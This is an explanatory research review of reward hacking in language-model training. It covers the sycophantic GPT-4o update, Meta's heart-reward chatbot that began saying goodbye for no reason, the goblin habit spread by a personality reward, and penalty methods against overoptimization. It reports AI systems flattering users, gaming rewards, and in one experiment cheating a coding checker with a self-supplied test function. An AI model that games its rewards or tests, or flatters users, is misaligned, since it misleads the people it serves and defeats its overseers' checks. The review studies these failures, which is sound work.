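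OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on randomly chosen groups. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. The update had been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the good result partly reflected that training had worked as intended. It was poor evidence that the reward was sound, for the same reason that a held-out reward model misses errors it shares with the one used in training.

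OpenAI's human testers were more useful. Experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users in the test had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a newspaper investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a stronger internal warning than OpenAI's own account does. It reports that OpenAI compared several candidate updates and that users of the winning one, known internally as HH, were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says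 that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta, shows more directly what happens when a developer gives user approval more weight. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a response with a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict these reactions.

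Only about 0.1% of responses received a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of 1 million examples. It chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use of the product. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

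The predictions initially looked reliable for versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. Across ten such versions, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. However, the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, and only the weight on hearts differed. Meta tested them on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

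| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a large relative increase, but it means only about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed.

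The aggressive version also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. A policy can easily produce the goodbye without the pleasant conversation. Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so responses trained with the heart reward were not directly scored for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scored well for helpfulness, but left this for future work.

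They reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. The moderate version did not repeat its goodbyes in the same way, but it used the word almost three times as often as the baseline, so a milder form of the behavior had probably begun at the lower weight. They claim in the introduction that the method maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score and a fall in the safety score for both versions.

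Users gave more hearts as Meta increased the weight on predicted hearts, so the reward model still tracked the reaction it was meant to predict. But helpfulness fell, and hearts were a poor measure of it. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the helpfulness scores came from another reward model rather than new human ratings, but the goodbyes are visible in the responses.

### How much the two cases prove

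Meta's experiment is the stronger evidence about cause because Meta trained the three versions identically except for the weight on hearts. The rise in hearts and the change in tone can therefore be attributed to that weight. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no ablation, a test that repeats the training with one component removed. A useful ablation would have been to retrain the April update without the thumbs reward and compare the sycophancy of the two versions.

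Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation than OpenAI's post did. Several teams examined HH after the rollback and concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their conclusion makes the thumbs reward a more likely cause, but the article includes no measurements from the investigation.

Some of the sycophancy seems to have had a source earlier than the additional thumbs reward, which OpenAI's account presents as new in April. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, known internally as GG, and kept GG to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged had been too sycophantic.

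Memory could also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases where stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The profile alone causes this increase, so it can occur without any change to the reward.

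Sycophancy may also come from the examples used in supervised training. Each ChatGPT update involves new post-training, which normally begins with such examples. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three tests. By the end of supervised training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after training on preferences. The preference stage increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after supervised training, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, occurred when one developer trained its model with verifiable rewards after the preference stage.

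These models learned preferences through DPO or a variant of it, and their developers did not use a reward based on users' thumbs ratings in a live product. The results therefore provide little evidence of how such a reward affected GPT-4o. They do show that sycophancy alone is not evidence of an over-optimized reward. Shapira and colleagues similarly point out that most research on RLHF is observational and does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

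It is also unclear whether OpenAI overoptimized a reward in the strict sense. The company did not publish the thumbs reward or user ratings from successive points in training, so outsiders cannot see whether the two diverged. Users in the A/B test preferred the update, which suggests training had given them what they rewarded. The public complaints don't refute this, because they came from people who chose to complain. Flattery may also please someone in a single exchange but become irritating or harmful over weeks, as OpenAI's first post implied.

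If so, the main fault was a gap between what raters preferred and what developers wanted, as in OpenAI's 2019 summarization project, and collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or predicting them better would not have closed that gap.

### Criticism and OpenAI's promises

Both prominent and ordinary users complained. VentureBeat reported that they included Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that solving the problem fully would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Others were astonished that OpenAI had no sycophancy test for launches, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

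OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite users to try updates early, and explain even small updates and their known limitations. It said it would revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

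OpenAI kept some of these promises. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, includes sycophancy results. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on an offline test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

OpenAI achieved this partly by scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as an additional reward in training. In the section on sycophancy, OpenAI doesn't say whether an independent grader produced the test results. If the same grader was used in training and testing, the results may overstate the improvement. OpenAI also doesn't say there whether it let users try the model early, as it had proposed, or what score would have blocked the launch.

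There is also some evidence of better documentation. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares safety results for the new version with those for the 15 August version. This kind of information was missing in April, although this time it came more than three weeks after the update.

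But many users found GPT-5 cold. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and announced in October that people could choose a personality more like it. The choice of personalities fulfilled another promise, though a reward for one of them later spread an odd verbal habit through GPT-5 models. Also in October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

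## 2025–2026: How a personality reward spread a verbal habit through GPT-5 models

In late 2025, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more often, usually in metaphors. Users reported the phrase "because ovens are filthy little goblins," according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces much of the habit to a reward intended for one optional personality. The evidence about cause is firmer than in OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o rollback, because the company checked how individual rewards had scored responses during training.

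### Counting the goblins

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't publish the earlier rates, and it was not especially alarmed at the time.

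GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI broke down the mentions by personality, a ChatGPT setting that changes the system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere:

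(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

These shares also imply an upper limit on the unpublished rate of goblin mentions. If every Nerdy response had mentioned a goblin exactly once, and no other response had done so more than once, about 3.8% of all ChatGPT responses would have included a mention. The actual rate was presumably far lower.

The prompt explains part of the concentration, as OpenAI acknowledges, since a model instructed to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk about fantasy games more often. A comparison of two models under the same personality is more informative, and PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives such figures from one of OpenAI's charts:

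| Personality | Change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Decrease |

Mentions under Nerdy rose to about 40 times their earlier rate. Unless OpenAI also rewrote the prompt, most of that increase must have come from changes to the model.

### What the audit compared

OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how each reward had scored responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to responses containing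 either word.

Comparing responses to the same task removes error caused by differences between tasks. For example, responses to requests for fantasy stories might mention goblins more often and also score higher, which would make the word appear to raise scores even if it had no effect on them.

The audit doesn't show that the word itself earned the extra reward. Responses that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward was for playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by adding or removing the word and scoring the response again, much as its summarization team added "What should I do?" to summaries in 2020. Either way, reinforcement learning makes the whole response more likely, including any word that is common in high-scoring responses. But the distinction matters for the remedy, because if the reward favours a whole style, removing one word leaves room for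 another. Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, expects that kind of substitution.

The 76.2% figure counts datasets and gives no indication of how much higher the scores were. A small difference might have been enough. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers scored each response with two judges that had different preferences, then split one judge's reward into two parts:

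r = c + αs

Here c is the average of the two scores, s is half the difference between them, and α controls how much of that difference remains in the reward. When α is 1, the reward is unchanged. Setting α to 0 stopped the judge's preference from reaching the policy in both settings tested, although s made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. However, the effect can be fragile, as another of the paper's results disappeared when the researchers reworded the sentence describing the preference.

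OpenAI does not say how it computed the Nerdy reward. Mother Jones describes responses receiving high rankings from human evaluators, but OpenAI's account mentions no raters. The reward could have come from a model trained on human comparisons or from a language model following written instructions. It is therefore unclear whether the case involved a reward model in the strict sense, and whether any human rater preferred responses that mentioned goblins.

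### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading to other responses, it tracked how often the habit appeared during training with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Equal relative increases can differ greatly in absolute terms. If mentions rose from 1% to 4% of Nerdy responses and from 0.01% to 0.04% of the others, both rates would have quadrupled. Training would produce roughly this pattern if it raised the log-odds of the word by the same amount under both prompts. Both conditions use the same parameters, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one can easily do so in the other.

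The figures for the released models look quite different, with a 40-fold rise under Nerdy and a rise of less than twofold under the default personality. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. Other parts of training may have made the default style plainer again, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 presumably differed in much more than this reward.

OpenAI thinks that reused training data then carried the habit further:

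1. The Nerdy reward favours playful responses, and some of these mention goblins.
2. Reinforcement learning makes such responses more common.
3. Developers use some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. A model trained to imitate those examples produces the words more readily, including in responses that developers might use again.

After the third step, the habit no longer depends on the reward that started it, because training on the examples can pass on the goblin references even if a developer deletes the reward.

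OpenAI searched the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

That increase is consistent with the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the reused examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company doesn't say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. An ablation that left out the creature examples would have shown whether they contributed to the increase.

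### An experiment with smaller models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this case to study when a habit learned under one system prompt appears under others. They had a small model answer ordinary requests while always mentioning a goblin, then fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the answers. One of the training system prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

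How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When they trained it under the nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly within that prompt, where the rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under others.

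The researchers also tried training in two stages, first without a system prompt and then with a persona. The figures are averages over three personas:

| Training | Goblin mentions under the persona prompt | Goblin mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In a model that already had the habit without a persona, persona training raised goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. On its own, the same training barely spread the habit, which seems to count against OpenAI's explanation. But ChatGPT was closer to the first case, since its default personality already mentioned goblins occasionally, though far less than half the time.

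The experiment also suggests that the prompts attached to reused data matter. If OpenAI placed Nerdy responses in its supervised data under a generic prompt, or with no prompt, the habit probably spread more widely than it would have with the Nerdy prompt attached. OpenAI doesn't say which it did.

These models learned by imitating answers that always contained a goblin, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the effect of a reward. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on coding problems whose checker it could fool by supplying its own test function. The model learned to cheat under a prompt describing an expert programmer, and it cheated in 49.8% of responses under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. A habit learned from a reward can therefore spread across prompts, although a programmer prompt is probably less distinctive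 than a nerdy persona.

### Outside measurements and an earlier start

People outside OpenAI also noticed the creature words. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the operators of Chatbot Arena, who plotted these words across successive GPT models and confirmed the trend in their own traffic. The site did not tell the models to avoid such words. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* describes users who ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a tool for running autonomous agents, and found that it called software bugs gremlins and goblins.

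*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports difficulty reproducing the habit. In ten attempts per prompt, GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word beginning with G and ending in N, or topics in a conversation about fantasy. GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" as its favourite word eight times out of ten. The article interprets the results as evidence that RLHF was not the cause, but a note added later points to OpenAI's explanation.

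These tests were poorly suited to the habit OpenAI described, a tendency to use goblins as metaphors. They were also too small to detect a rare word. If a goblin appears in one response in 200, a set of ten responses will contain none 95% of the time.

The habit may have begun months before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) searched the author's own conversations and found "gremlin" in November 2024, from GPT-4o, and "goblin" in March 2025. The author noticed the words mainly in casual conversation and suspected they came from social media, where people jokingly call themselves goblins and gremlins. One person's logs aren't enough to establish a trend, but OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started before it noticed. The Nerdy reward probably amplified a habit the models already had, since reinforcement learning can only reward words that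 the policy produces.

Another explanation, from a commenter in the discussion thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, is that engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine" and that such metaphors compress a complicated idea into one word. This could explain why the models had the words available, but not why their use rose so sharply under one personality.

### Did the answers get worse?

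OpenAI's evidence shows that the Nerdy personality reward favoured something the company hadn't intended, and that the resulting habit spread beyond that personality. OpenAI didn't publish a curve of the reward against human preference, so the evidence doesn't show whether or when further training began to make responses worse.

A rising count of goblin mentions is a poor substitute for that curve. OpenAI thought a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the situation requires, and cautions that raw frequency isn't enough to identify one. For example, a goblin might suit a joke about a messy kitchen but irritate someone reading a bug report.

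Human ratings of successive checkpoints could have shown when a decline began, but only if Nerdy was rated separately from the other personalities. People who had chosen Nerdy might have liked the metaphors long after other users tired of them. In that case the reward would have worked fairly well for Nerdy, and most of the harm would have come from the habit spreading to other personalities. An average over all users could easily hide this difference, since Nerdy produced only one response in 40. Bogdanovici also points out that OpenAI omitted confidence intervals, a breakdown by type of task, and estimates of how much the prompt, the reward and the supervised data each contributed.

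The words were at least easy to search for. If a reward slightly favoured unwarranted confidence, or a particular way of structuring an argument, that habit could spread through the same reuse of data, and word counts would not reveal it.

### Fixes that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4's reasoning version fell. This removed the prompt that led to most of them but left the model's parameters unchanged. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples containing them.

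None of this could undo what GPT-5.5 had already learned. Employees noticed its habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the standing prompt there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction barred the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

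Zhao and colleagues tested a training penalty that doesn't require anyone to spot the habit first. It is a KL penalty on changes in the model's responses when there is no system prompt, and it leaves the model free to change under the training prompt. For the 4-billion-parameter model trained to mention goblins under the helpful assistant prompt, the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer could use this method to confine a personality to one prompt, but it would also confine any improvement the developer wanted to spread.

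It is unclear how well OpenAI's fixes worked in later models. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest releases. OpenAI's September note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna addresses stock terminology and awkward phrasing with side-by-side examples, which can illustrate an improvement but can't measure how often the old habits still appear.

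## 2026: Short preference stages, rubrics and penalties written during training

By 2026, developers could use verifiable rewards for much of their training in mathematics, coding and tool use, but counselling, fiction and ordinary conversation still had no correct answers to check responses against. For these tasks, some developers kept training against learned reward models and tried to limit overoptimization, while others had a language model judge responses against written criteria.

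Two 2026 publications describe whole training pipelines. *GLM-5* covers a model that Zhipu released. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that Amazon researchers built on one of Zhipu's open base models, and presents it as a recipe for other teams rather than the training record of an Amazon product. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments on models that had already finished training elsewhere. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear decline in one such experiment at the digital health company Sword Health.

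### Rufus-Air: preference training comes last

The Rufus-Air pipeline has eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's model. After supervised training, the policy goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. Chang and colleagues put training against a preference reward model last because they consider such a reward especially vulnerable to reward hacking. DeepSeek had also used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage.

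The team ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could game each reward. The instruction-following stage used a language model judge but came fairly early, because the policy could already do most of what the judge checked. The team saw no serious reward hacking there. Every stage changes the same parameters, so putting the riskiest reward last doesn't protect the skills learned earlier. The team says its order worked but doesn't claim it is the best possible.

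The final stage used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, to train a policy with 106 billion. The policy generated new answers to 75,815 prompts from the comparison data that Anthropic released in 2022. When the team instead tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a public dataset with more complex requests, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team concluded that the reward model could not reliably score answers to those prompts.

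Answers had already grown longer during supervised training and training on verifiable rewards, without becoming correspondingly more useful, so the padding did not start with the preference reward. The team added a linear length penalty to the final stage. The penalty lowers an overlong answer's score only if that score is positive, so an overlong answer that scores −2 stays at −2. The zero point is arbitrary, so how much padding lowers a score depends partly on where zero falls. The account of the stage doesn't include the length at which the penalty begins or how steep it is.

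Every five steps, the team scored the policy's answers to held-out prompts from Arena-Hard, a public test of open-ended requests. The scores came from the same Skywork model that trained the policy, so the resulting curve can show whether gains in reward carry over to new prompts, but not whether the policy is exploiting the reward model.

Amazon shipped the checkpoint from iteration 29. Chang and colleagues mark it on their graphs but do not explain in their account of the stage why they chose it. Each iteration used 768 prompts with five answers to each, so the policy had trained on about 111,000 answers by then and had used less than a third of the available prompts.

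Separate evaluations at the start and end of the stage are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the policy's answers against those of an early GPT-4 model. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while its scores on three tests of mathematics and instruction following changed by at most 1.3 points. The policy evidently improved by this judge's standard, but two measurements cannot show whether it peaked earlier in the stage, and there are no accompanying human ratings. Zhipu's own assistant, built on the same base model, still scored higher than the finished model on creative writing, at 60.3%.

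### GLM-5: several rewards and a repair stage

Zhipu's general training combines reward models that output only a score with generative reward models, which are harder to exploit but, according to *GLM-5*, less consistent in their judgements. The rewards cover factual errors, empathetic tone, and the quality of particular tasks such as translation and role-playing.

Zhipu also used responses by expert human writers as examples of style, because it had found that optimizing only on model-written responses tended to produce verbose and formulaic text. Its description of general training includes no measurements of reward hacking.

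Unlike Amazon, Zhipu did not end with the preference rewards. It noticed that training for one goal after another could erode earlier skills, so it added a final stage in which checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers. The policy writes a response, and each token receives the value

A = log(π_teacher / π)

where π_teacher is the probability that the teacher gives the token and π is the probability that the current policy gives it. If the teacher gives a token 40% and the policy gives it 10%, A is ln(4), or about 1.39, and training makes the token more likely.

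This stage could restore a skill like the coding ability DeepSeek's policy lost during preference training, whether or not reward hacking caused the loss. But one of the teachers is the checkpoint from general training, so the stage could also pass on any exploit the policy learned there.

### Rubrics and written judgements

Baldo and colleagues cite reports from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as examples of work that scores open-ended responses against written criteria, or rubrics. They object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and they cite a study in which psychiatrists using the same rubric agreed poorly in their ratings of model responses.

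*RubricArmor* (2026) cites research by Mahmoud and others in which policies learned to satisfy a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their responses fell. It also describes a countermeasure called Rubric Dropout, which randomly omits some of the criteria at every training step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice.

The experiments with biased judges in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also help explain when such exploits appear. The bias was a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Where reward hacking occurred, it began between steps 68 and 478, and it tended to begin sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers early in training. In the slowest case, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones.

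A short training stage may therefore end before the policy starts exploiting some flaws, but it offers less protection against a flaw that good answers tend to trigger. The damage can outweigh the benefit of training. On a health benchmark, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques by generative reward models with critiques by people. Even strong models often chose the better response but gave a flawed critique, which the researchers estimated typically happened in 20–30% of correct choices. A guess between two responses is right half the time, so training a model only on whether it chose correctly also rewards lucky guesses.

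The Alibaba researchers then also rewarded judges for matching the main points of the human critiques. They found that rewarding only the share of human points covered tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a judge could list as many criticisms as possible, so they chose a measure that also penalizes unmatched points.

Judges vary widely in how much a policy can exploit them. *SeekJudge* (2026) measures this on computer tasks where a program can also check the result. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for 75 steps against each of three judges and compared the judge's pass rate with the program's. With CUAJudge, the judge's pass rate rose 25.0 points more than the program's. With the other two judges, the differences were 4.2 and 2.9 points.

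GRPO can amplify a judge's errors too, because dividing by the spread of a group's rewards magnifies small differences. Chang and colleagues tested this in Rufus-Air's search stage, where a language model scores the results, by comparing two training runs that differed only in whether they used this division. The run without it scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8 compared with 49.7 to 58.7.

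### A counsellor trained on psychologists' preferences

Baldo and colleagues kept a preference reward model as the main reward, arguing that it can capture qualities that are hard to write down. Their proprietary reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open, post-trained model from Alibaba that Sword Health fine-tuned further for clinical use. The team trained it to write the counsellor's next reply in real, anonymized conversations. In a second experiment, they trained the original Qwen model to write short stories, with a public reward model scoring them.

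Each run lasted 200 steps of 512 responses, or 102,400 in all. Rufus-Air's policy generated slightly more responses in its preference stage, but Amazon used larger batches and made only about 58 updates. The number of responses alone is therefore a poor guide to how heavily a policy was optimized against its reward.

The team used outside benchmarks as the gold standard. In MindEval, the policy counsels simulated patients with 50 profiles, and a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model scores 96 stories, and final scores range from 0 to 100. The table compares training on the reward model alone with training that also used Dynalize, the team's penalty method.

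| Training | MindEval, best checkpoint | MindEval, step 200 | Creative writing, best checkpoint | Creative writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. Each peak is the best of many noisy checkpoints, so it is probably partly luck, and the true declines may be somewhat smaller. But the counselling decline doesn't depend on one judge. On the same conversations, the score fell from 3.85 to 3.54 when rated by Kimi-K3 and from 3.90 to 3.36 when rated by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

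The responses became repetitive. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's private reasoning also changed, although the reward model did not score it. In creative writing, the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

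One counselling example shows a more serious fault. A client said that he had met his wife after her dental appointment and they had eaten ice cream. The over-trained policy called this a fond memory and asked what she had been like on "that first date".

Scores on all five MindEval criteria fell between the best checkpoint and the end of training. About half of the total decline came from the criterion for natural language, repeated phrases and formulaic structure, which dropped from 3.29 to 2.52. Clinical accuracy slipped from 3.66 to 3.54. By the judge's scores, the policy mainly became more mechanical as a counsellor and only slightly less competent.

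No patients or readers rated the results, and the psychologists whose preferences trained the reward model did not compare the checkpoints. If the psychologists had agreed with the benchmark, that would have confirmed that the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model. But they might have preferred the later replies when reading them one at a time, since a single "Okay" is harmless and the repetition is obvious only across many replies.

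### Penalties written during training

Dynalize adds penalties to the reward as faults appear:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the responses that scored above average for their prompt.
2. It describes a habit as a specific fault that a judge could recognize in a single response. The fault must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and another check rejects any that an existing penalty covers.
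3. A smaller model checks every new response for all the current faults.
4. The method drops a penalty once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

The policy then trains on

r = r_RM − 0.5 × n

where r_RM is the reward model's score and n is the number of penalties that the response triggers. Suppose a wordy reply scores 1.6 and triggers three penalties, while a plain one scores 0.9 and triggers none. The wordy reply ends up with 0.1 and the plain one with 0.9, so training now favours the plain reply.

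The counselling run produced 20 penalties. They covered stacked questions, heavy use of dashes, unrequested explanations of why a technique works, and telling clients what they had realized before they had said so. Over 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties had at least one of these faults, and the average was more than four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two.

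The method responds to faults only after they appear. Replies opening with "Okay" spread just as quickly under Dynalize as in ordinary training until a penalty covered them. The policy trained with penalties also ended slightly below its peak on both benchmarks, so the method greatly reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Its best checkpoints still beat the best ones from ordinary training, so stopping the ordinary run at the ideal moment would not have matched it. However, the counselling result rests on one run of each kind.

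About half of Dynalize's advantage on MindEval at the end of training came from the criterion for natural, unformulaic language, and many of the penalties target formulaic language. The instructions to GLM 5.2 listed typical faults to look for, including excess length, stacked questions and formulaic openings, so it did not find all of these faults on its own.

It is also debatable whether every penalty describes a fault. Explaining how an exercise works or offering a client two options can be good counselling, and the reward model may have scored such replies highly because psychologists liked them. Dynalize lets a language model overrule that preference. This could correct a habit that the policy has taken too far, but it could also substitute the language model's own preferences, which the benchmark's judge may share. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and was the main judge. The other two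 judges agreed with it, so a quirk of GLM 5.2 is a less likely explanation for the results, but this does not show that clinicians would agree.

### Retraining on the discovered faults

Developers can also use a list of known faults to improve a reward model. Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 new pairs from responses the policy generated during training. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and had scored in roughly the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original training data and retrained the reward model.

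Even with the new reward model, MindEval scores again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing. Most of the faults that Dynalize found in a run with this reward model were new, apparently because correcting one set of biases had led the policy to exploit others.

The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons, 78.5% and 78.6%. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models to use tools, warns that accuracy is not enough for choosing a reward model because it can hide the errors that matter most in training. One such error is ranking a worse attempt above a better one in the group the algorithm compares.

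This was a limited test of retraining, because Sword Health retrained only once and no psychologist labelled the new pairs. Anthropic and Meta had collected fresh human comparisons over several rounds. Sword Health's old reward model also helped choose the preferred responses, so any bias that the penalties had missed could remain in the new data. Correcting known faults once was not enough in this experiment, but repeated retraining on fresh human judgements might still work.

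Multi-turn training did not solve the problem either. The team had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so that the reward model would receive the earlier replies as input and might score repetition lower. The benchmark score still fell while the reward rose, and some of the same behaviors returned, including stacked questions.

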